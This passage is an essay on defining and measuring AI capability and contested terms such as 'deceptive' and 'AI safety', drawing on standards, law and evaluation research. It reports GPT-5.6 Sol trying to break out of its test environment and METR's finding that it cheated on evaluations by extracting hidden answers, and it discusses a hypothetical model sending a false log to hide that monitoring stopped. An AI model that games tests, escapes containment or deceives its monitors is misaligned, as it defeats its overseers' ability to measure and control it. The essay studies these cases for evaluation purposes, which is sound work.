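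A model's capabilities also do not show how it tends to behave. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment, after turning off the safeguards that could have stopped the models. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra, the more capable model, never did.

### Changes after August 2026

OpenAI used the 2025 wording of the Critical level when it assessed Astra, but said in August that it would revise the framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. At each stage, the company asks whether its protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and for what the model can access. A capability that needs few protections in an isolated laboratory may need many more on a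 customer's computer.

OpenAI's leaders then proposed thresholds for the whole industry. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they suggested basing these partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. The leaders also wanted the first threshold to prioritize how well people can monitor a model, so it would depend on the people as well as the model.

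Perplexity is a poor substitute for capability in the conditional sense. In the invented example, step-by-step reasoning raised the success rate per attempt from 60% to 90% without changing the model's parameters, so the model's perplexity on a fixed text would have stayed the same. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses such gains and is hard to compare between laboratories, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report.

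### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026 the nonprofit research group METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean the model can run for ten hours.

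METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts.

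| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the estimate is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | What the model completes within the rules, given how often it cheats |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | What it completes when it doesn't cheat |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range where METR trusts its tasks | What it can get a passing result on by any means |

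The model's horizon depends on the rule for counting cheating. Suppose the model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in 6, fails in 6 and passes by cheating in 8. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 6 out of 20, or 30%, and its horizon is shorter than 16 hours. If the evaluators discard the cheating attempts, the rate is 6 out of 12, or 50%, and the horizon is 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 14 out of 20, or 70%, and the horizon is longer than 16 hours.

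METR normally counts cheating as failure. This suits a company that wants to know how much acceptable work it would get from the model. But the resulting horizon reflects both the model's skill and its tendency to cheat, and METR thinks the prompt and task wording can affect that tendency. Clearer instructions might raise the horizon without making the model any better at programming.

Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated comes closest to Harding and Sharadin's method, which throws out any output that isn't directed at the task. It helps estimate what the model would achieve if it couldn't cheat. Harding and Sharadin also warn that fewer attempts give weaker evidence. METR had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval runs from 13 hours to more than five years of full-time work. The estimate may also be too high if the model cheated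 mainly on tasks it couldn't complete without cheating.

Counting cheating as success helps someone who wants to know how easily the model can defeat a test. But the time horizon in hours is then misleading, because it describes how long the intended task takes a person. Finding a hidden answer may take far less work, so a 270-hour horizon wouldn't show that the model could produce software that takes a person 270 hours to write.

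The choice of rule also affects comparisons between models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The highest figure would put it far ahead, but the comparison would be fair only if METR scored both models by the same rule.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and did not reach Critical in AI self-improvement. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

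### Whether the ordinary meaning of "capability" rules out any of these choices

A student who copies an exam answer may have been able to work it out herself. Ordinary English distinguishes what someone didn't do from what she couldn't do, so the 11.3-hour figure alone doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is unable to do longer tasks honestly. Copying doesn't show that the student could have worked out the answer either, so an evaluator who counted cheating as success and reported that the model "can do software tasks that take 270 hours" would be misusing the word "can", at least without a warning. If the estimate were reliable, the evaluator could correctly say that the model can get a passing result on such tasks.

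The ordinary meaning thus limits how evaluators may describe a result more than it limits which rule they may use. It partly supports discarding the cheating, since people often say someone can do something when she would succeed if she tried. But it doesn't settle every case. If a model cheated on every long task whatever the prompt, some people would say it could do the work honestly but doesn't, and others would say it can't. They may be holding different circumstances fixed, so an evaluator has to state which ones she is holding fixed.

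For a dangerous capability, the right rule about whether to count cheating also depends on the danger. A test of whether a model could automate AI research should exclude cheating, because a program that only appears to work doesn't advance the research. But there is good reason to count it when testing whether a model could break into a computer system, since attackers look for ways in that the designers didn't intend. When GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the hidden source code, it failed a programming task, but it also gave some evidence of skill at getting around restrictions.

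## Whether standards and laws can define terms by purpose

Standards committees and legislatures have the authority to define words in their own documents, and they usually choose a meaning that suits the document's purpose. When a law or standard defines a term, the judge or engineer applying it has less choice than evaluators who disagree about how to count cheating, who can each publish their own figure. Even then, a test may fail to measure what the definition describes, and readers may draw conclusions that only the ordinary meaning would support.

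### From a broad concept to a score

Social scientists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because they measure concepts such as democracy and ideology, which people define in different ways. In 2001 the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier distinguished four levels of measurement. Wallach, Desai and colleagues adapted them to the evaluation of AI systems in *Position* (2025). The table shows how the levels apply when a committee wants to test shops' chatbots for deception.

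| Level | What it is | The committee's version |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | The broad range of meanings people associate with a word | Everything people mean by "deceptive" |
| Systematized concept | An explicit definition that connects the word to things people can observe | Giving false stock figures that make a purchase more likely |
| Measuring instruments | The tools and procedures that produce the measurements | Instructions for comparing messages with the stock records, and a rule for counting |
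| Measurements | The results | 20 conversations out of 100 |

The committee's purpose can properly guide the step from the background concept to the systematized concept. "Deceptive" has too many meanings for one test to capture, so the committee has to choose among them. Wallach and colleagues want evaluators to make this choice explicit and keep it separate from the design of the test. Shoppers could then object to the definition without understanding the software.

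Once the committee has a definition, the definition's purpose can't make a bad test good. Suppose the committee counts 20 conversations with false figures but never checks whether those figures made a purchase more likely. Some may have put customers off, for example by telling them that nothing was left. If so, the score is too high by the committee's own definition, however cheap and convenient the test is. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that Adcock and Collier call a measurement valid when its scores accurately reflect the systematized concept, which here is the committee's definition.

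Wallach and colleagues work through the harder example of text that demeans social groups. An evaluator might first choose which groups to consider, then look for patterns that researchers associate with demeaning language, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. If the score is the number of such patterns, a message with two animal comparisons and one disease comparison scores 3. The evaluator still has to decide who will do the counting. Sociolinguists may be better at recognizing the patterns, while members of the groups may notice things that outsiders miss.

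### What validity can and can't settle

Wallach and colleagues describe seven kinds of evidence about validity. For the chatbot test, they lead to questions like these.

| Kind of validity | A question for the committee |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the definition and the test look reasonable? |
| Content | Does the definition reflect the most important aspects of deception, and does the test fit the definition? |
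| Convergent | Are the scores similar to those from established tests of deception? |
| Discriminant | Do the scores differ from those for something else, such as rudeness? |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores support what people already know, for instance that misled customers complain more? |
| Predictive | Do the scores predict something outside the test, such as requests for refunds? |
| Consequential | What happens to customers, shops and testers when people use the test? |

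Several of these questions apply to the definition as well as the test, so having a purpose doesn't justify every definition. In the demeaning-text example, a colleague might object that the chosen patterns leave out slurs. Counting the patterns more carefully wouldn't help, because the fault is in the definition. The evaluator could answer that another program already catches slurs and that she only wants to find subtler language. That would be a good reason to leave slurs out, but then she shouldn't report her score as the total amount of demeaning text.

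Content validity resembles Carnap's requirement that a replacement be similar to the old concept. It would rule out defining "justice" as footwear, but it probably wouldn't rule out either the functional or the intentional definition of deception, since producing false beliefs for gain and doing so knowingly are both important parts of what people have in mind. The committee can choose between them according to its purpose, but a definition that passed these tests wouldn't show that the committee had discovered what deception is.

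Evidence of validity also depends on the context. A test that works for shops' chatbots may not work for medical ones, where a misleading answer can do harm even if it doesn't lead to a sale. Wallach and colleagues accept that nobody has a definite rule for how much evidence is enough, but think people should demand more when the stakes are high.

They complain that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to a test. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, define stereotypes only in general terms, so the online workers who helped build them had to rely on their own ideas. One worker might count a true generalization about a group as a stereotype when another wouldn't. Chehbouni and colleagues found a similar problem in research that uses language models to grade summaries. The creators of one benchmark told human raters that "fluency" means how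 well written and grammatical the individual sentences are. Of three later papers that compared language models with these raters, one used that definition, another wrote its own, and the third gave none. Even if the models' grades match the human ratings, it is hard to tell what quality both are measuring.

In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) propose a way to justify a choice of definition. They would first ask why having a concept such as fairness is valuable in a given setting, then choose a specific conception that serves that function, and only then choose a measure.

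Lending shows why the order matters. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 60 people in the richer group and 30 in the poorer group would repay a loan. If the bank lends to exactly those 90 people, it fails a test of equal approval rates, because it approves 60% of one group and 30% of the other. It passes a test of equal false positive rates, because it lends to nobody who would default. To approve 60% of the poorer group, it would have to lend to 30 people who wouldn't repay, raising that group's false positive rate from 0 to 30 out of 70, or about 43%.

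Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite simulations in which equal approval rates sometimes left disadvantaged groups worse off, because the harm from extra defaults outweighed the benefit of more loans. Someone who chose equal approval rates to help poorer applicants could learn from such results that she had chosen the wrong measure. But the simulations don't show whether "fairness" ought to serve that purpose. Belleri's point about "family", that people can describe a concept's function in more than one way, applies to "fairness" too.

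### Asking a language model to write the definition

Writing an explicit definition takes time, which is one reason researchers skip it. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could help by using OpenAI's o3 to define hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy (empathy in conversations between people and AI systems).

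In the simpler of their two methods, Agarwal and colleagues gave the model a description of the task, the criteria for a good definition and a format to follow. In the more elaborate one, one copy of the model searched the literature, others posed as experts and proposed signs of the concept, and two more wrote and criticized drafts. The researchers compared the results with reference definitions, which they had converted by hand from earlier papers into the same format.

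Two experts, one for each concept, scored the definitions from 1 to 5. Each spent about 15 hours on the task. They could judge the simple method on only the first three qualities because it left no record of how the model reached its definition.

| Quality | Hate: several agents | Hate: one prompt | Hate: reference | Empathy: several agents | Empathy: one prompt | Empathy: reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
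| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Ease of measurement | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Fineness of distinctions | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Traceable sources | 3 | – | 4 | 2 | – | 5 |
| Completeness | 4 | – | 4 | 4 | – | 4 |
| Relevance to those concerned | 4 | – | 2 | 4 | – | 4 |

The model's definitions were easier to measure and made finer distinctions than the reference definitions, but the reference definitions came from papers that weren't written for this format. All three definitions of hate-based rhetoric got the lowest possible score for clarity. Some entries were circular, such as one that explained "race/ethnicity" as references to groups by race and ethnicity. An entry for emotional support listed phrases for a computer to search for, such as "here for you". The list is easy to apply but doesn't explain what emotional support is.

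Agarwal and colleagues also measured how much one definition reveals about another. They labeled a set of texts under both definitions and trained a simple statistical model to predict the second set of labels from the first. For each label, they calculated

recoverability = 1 − (prediction loss / entropy),

where entropy measures how uncertain the label is before the model sees anything else. If a label applies to half the texts, its entropy is 1 bit. If the first definition's labels reduce the loss to 0.6 bits, recoverability is 0.4. A score of 1 would mean that the second definition's labels could be predicted perfectly.

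The average scores ranged from 0.345 to 0.505 for hate-based rhetoric and from 0.124 to 0.317 for empathy. So definitions of the same word can draw quite different distinctions, although inconsistent labeling could also lower the scores. The scores don't show which definition is best.

Both experts were co-authors, and nobody tested whether the definitions led to better measurements. The results are most encouraging for producing a first draft that people can criticize. Agarwal and colleagues don't treat the simulated experts as a substitute for real experts or for the people a definition affects, who may have their own views about its purpose.

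### How standards bodies write definitions

The drafting rules of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) forbid circular definitions and require that a definition be able to replace the term in its context. Metanorma, a project that makes software for writing standards, reproduces these rules online. oneM2M, which writes standards for connected devices, also requires that a definition be able to replace its term.

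Suppose a standard defines a "deceptive chatbot" as a "chatbot whose messages produce false beliefs that benefit its operator". The definition passes the substitution test if it can replace the term in a rule such as "Shops must not use a deceptive chatbot" and the sentence still makes sense, which it does.

This test catches errors of form, but it doesn't show whether a definition fits ordinary usage, because defining "justice" as footwear would also pass. It is more useful for checking arguments. Someone might write that a deceptive chatbot must know the true figure, so better stock records won't help. After the substitution, the claim is that a chatbot whose messages produce profitable false beliefs must know the true figure. The definition doesn't support this, and the mistake is much easier to see without the word "deceptive".

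ISO and IEC also don't allow a definition to contain a requirement. They define the moisture content of a material as the mass of evaporable water divided by the volume of dry material, and a separate note contains the instruction to state the method of evaporation. Applied to deception, the same rule would separate what counts as a deceptive chatbot from whether shops may use one. The committee could then exempt an exercise that trains staff to spot false messages, while still classifying those messages as deceptive.

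Under another rule, drafters give each meaning of a word with two meanings its own labeled entry. "Die" has one entry labeled "extrusion", for a block with a hole through which plastic is pushed, and another labeled "moulding", for the parts that enclose a mold's cavity. A list of definitions also normally opens with the words "For the purposes of this document", which makes each definition a stipulation for that document.

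ISO (2022) keeps the substitution principle in its general standard on terminology and lists circular, inaccurate and negative definitions as deficient. The draft, *Terminology work* (ISO, 2021), treated stipulative definitions separately from précising definitions, which make an existing word more exact. The difference matters for "deceptive" because a committee that only wants to settle borderline cases has to leave the clear ones as they are.

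The 2023 glossary *The Language of Trustworthy AI*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives several definitions for some terms and names the source of each. That helps readers notice disagreements, but a company that has to pass a test needs to know which definition the testers will use.

### "Deceptive" in three laws

Lawmakers often leave "deceptive" undefined and let an agency or a court explain it. Three examples show how the explanation can depend on the law's purpose.

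The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a US ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The statute contains no general definition of "deceptive", so in 1983 the commission issued a policy statement. The commission said it would treat a representation, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The seller needn't intend to mislead anyone, and the commission needn't prove that anyone was actually misled. A seller's knowledge can still matter as evidence, because someone who knowingly makes a false claim probably expects it to influence buyers.

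The commission's majority presented this definition as a summary of earlier decisions. Two of the five commissioners dissented, arguing that it changed the legal meaning, because earlier decisions had required only that a practice have a tendency or capacity to deceive.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies if the techniques have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act doesn't define "deceptive", and "purposefully" could modify both "manipulative" and "deceptive" or only "manipulative".

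The European Commission's 2025 guidelines discuss deceptive techniques separately from purposefully manipulative ones. They describe deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people and influencing them in a way that undermines their free choice. A technique can therefore count as deceptive because of its effect alone. ISO's drafters might object that this explains "deceptive" with "deceiving". The Act's introductory recitals add that the company needn't intend significant harm. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

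California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, uses the word "deceptive" differently. Developers have to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, including cases where a model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Such a case counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit the behavior and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The law doesn't define "deceptive techniques" or mention a model's intentions, though "to subvert" suggests that the deception has some aim.

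| Law | Is "deceptive" defined? | Is intent required? | Purpose that best explains the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC's ban | Not in general by the statute, but by the 1983 policy statement | No | Stopping claims that distort consumers' choices |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Not by the Act, but explained in nonbinding guidelines | Not for deceptive techniques, on the guidelines' reading | Protecting people's ability to decide for themselves from serious interference |
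| California's SB 53 | No | Unclear, because of "to subvert" | Early warning that a developer may be losing control of a model |

The sales chatbot's "only two left" would probably be deceptive under the FTC's policy, because a reasonable shopper could believe it and it would affect her decision. The commission would take action against the shop, so it wouldn't have to decide whether a program can deceive anyone. The EU's ban probably wouldn't apply, since hurrying someone into an ordinary purchase is unlikely to cause significant harm, but EU consumer law might apply. SB 53 doesn't cover false messages to shoppers.

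Under SB 53, the program's internal workings may matter. Suppose a software fault causes a model to send its developer a false log, which hides that monitoring has stopped. The log misleads the developer, but it would be strange to say that the model sent it "to subvert" the monitoring. A court could require something like a belief or intention, or it could judge from the model's behavior what its action was directed at. The law's purpose is early warning, which is a reason to read it broadly, but a state office that received a report of every faulty log might miss serious incidents.

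The same law treats developers differently. It bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The difference is sensible because penalizing a false statement raises the question of blame, whereas a duty to report an incident mainly helps the state find out what happened.

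### When a court looks past the definition

Even an explicit definition may not completely replace a word's ordinary meaning, as the US Supreme Court showed in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, learned that her friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. She went to the friend's home at least 24 times and spread irritating chemicals on the friend's car, mailbox and doorknob. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, under a law that implemented an international treaty.

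That law defined a chemical weapon as a toxic chemical, unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as a peaceful industrial or medical one. A toxic chemical was any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. Bond's chemicals met that definition, and revenge wasn't a permitted purpose.

All nine justices ruled in Bond's favor. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for six of them that courts may consider the ordinary meaning of a defined term, especially when it conflicts with the breadth of the definition. Nobody would ordinarily say that Bond had used a chemical weapon. Read literally, the definition could cover a parent who thinks of poisoning a goldfish with a few drops of vinegar. Roberts also relied on the principle that Congress normally leaves local assaults to the states, and he expected a clearer sign that it had meant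 to change this.

Justice Antonin Scalia thought the definition plainly covered what Bond did. He argued that ordinary meaning can help clarify an ambiguous definition but can't make a clear one ambiguous. He would have held that Congress had no power to pass such a law. His objection has force because people need to know what a law forbids, and a definition helps them less if a court may decide that it goes further than the word suggests.

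Courts usually follow a clear definition, and the balance between federal and state power mattered in this case, so it doesn't show that they always prefer ordinary meaning. But it gives lawmakers a reason to choose their words carefully. If a legislature defined "deceptive chatbot" as any chatbot that gives a customer a false figure, a judge might hesitate to apply the term to an honest mistake. The ordinary meaning of "inaccurate sales chatbot" would support the same definition.

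### The dispute over "AI safety"

The same questions can arise about the name of a whole field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have. They think it should explain what the field's main research projects have in common and help reduce the harm that AI systems cause.

They defend a broad conception, on which research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or using AI systems. They think many researchers would accept this if asked but act as though the field were narrower. Some treat the field as mainly about catastrophes that future systems might cause, and others as a branch of safety engineering, which has its own methods for identifying hazards and reducing risk.

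Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that both narrower conceptions leave out work that belongs with the rest. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both appear in its training text, so it makes little sense to assign them to different fields. An engineering conception would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power. The broad conception also leaves out some questions, such as whether a company's power over people is legitimate, except where they concern harm.

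On the practical side, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. The first chooses which projects to fund and which experts to consult by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The second considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the first would prevent the most harm. It would still give priority to work on catastrophes if that work turned out to be the most valuable.

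This comparison doesn't quite show that people should adopt the broad conception. The first community does well because it funds the projects that prevent the most harm, and a new definition wouldn't by itself make funders do that. Funders who adopted it might still divide the money among popular causes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reasonably point out that the boundaries of a field influence who gets funding and whom politicians consult, but how much a change of definition would influence these things depends on how people behave.

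They also recognize that a concept too far from the field's usual understanding would risk changing the subject. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and many AI safety researchers have already done this with "safety". Engineers who build nuclear plants and aircraft have long treated safety as freedom from risk that isn't tolerable. People have to decide how much risk is tolerable for a particular use, and engineers then have to show that the system meets that limit.

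For example, an emergency shutdown system at the second of four standard levels is allowed to fail 0.1% to 1% of the times it is needed. If a plant needs it ten times a year, engineers can expect one failure every 10 to 100 years. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with AI companies' claims that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", which include no such number and no precise definition of a catastrophe.

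They make a similar complaint about "safety case". Traditionally, a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. They argue that AI companies use the term for arguments about a model's general capabilities, or for a way of setting the targets that a safety case is supposed to take as given. An official who knows the traditional meaning may think a company has met established military standards, and approve a system that doesn't meet them.

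The danger here is that people carry over inferences from a term's old meaning, which in this case is the one specialists use. Khlaaf and Myers West show clearly that the definitions differ. They give much less evidence that misunderstanding a term has led officials to approve particular systems, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm has already happened.

The engineers' definition of "safety" also serves a purpose, and it depends on what a society is willing to tolerate. Khlaaf and Myers West object mainly to companies setting that limit themselves, not to defining the term for a purpose. They think the limit should come from public deliberation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) raises a similar worry about "artificial general intelligence". A company that profits from a definition may still have a good one, but its interest is a reason for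 somebody else to check it.

The two positions on "AI safety" conflict less than they seem to. Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask what makes research part of a field, while Khlaaf and Myers West ask what justifies calling a system safe. A project that aims to reduce harm counts as AI safety research on the broad conception, but that is not evidence that any system is safe enough to control a weapon.

### Conditions on a definition chosen for a purpose

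These examples suggest that people who define a familiar word to suit their work should state the purpose, mark the word as a technical term, limit its scope, and give separate reasons for any conclusion that uses the word in its ordinary sense.

Suppose the trade association publishes the committee's test so that shops can estimate how much they may owe in refunds. The association could call the property "sales deception", say that the definition applies only to stock figures in its own tests, and report that a chatbot showed the property in 20 of 100 conversations. To say that the chatbot also lied, the association needs separate evidence that the chatbot believed its messages were false.

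Stating the purpose lets other people check whether the definition serves it, as the simulations of lending did for definitions of fairness. But groups sometimes agree on a text because they want different things from it. If a legislature had to agree on exactly why to ban deceptive practices, it might never pass the ban. An official purpose can also be incomplete or insincere, so critics still have to examine the definition's effects.

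Marking a term with a qualifier reminds readers that it has a special meaning. Specialists already do this when they label two senses of "die". For the public, a qualifier such as "sales" may not be enough. Marking a term can also mislead readers when its definition matches ordinary usage. If chemists wrote "chemical water" whenever they meant H2O, readers might wrongly think it was different from tap water.

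Limiting where a definition applies prevents it from causing trouble elsewhere, and ISO's opening phrase is an easy way to do this. But people repeat results without the documents they came from. The association could make shops print the committee's definition beside any result they advertise, although it can't control what a journalist writes. Laws have a further problem, because dishonest sellers can see from a narrow definition exactly how to avoid it. The FTC can apply a general word to tricks that nobody had thought of when Congress passed the ban.

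The demand for separate reasons does the most to prevent false conclusions, and the four philosophical positions treat it differently. Jackson and Chalmers would insist on it whenever the new definition departs from the ordinary one. Carnap could accept it for ordinary conclusions but would see no need for it within the theory that the new concept serves. Brigandt could add that biologists who share a goal would waste time defending every use of "gene" against an older meaning. Someone who thinks the new definition reveals what the word always meant might consider the demand unnecessary, but she would still have to argue for that view, and in doing so she would give the separate reasons.

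Someone who can't support the conclusion people ordinarily draw from a word may still have a reason to use it. A law or contract may already contain the word, or a test may concern one important part of what people mean by it. If the association has no such reason, it can call its test a check for false stock figures, and a shopper who reads the result will know what the committee counted.
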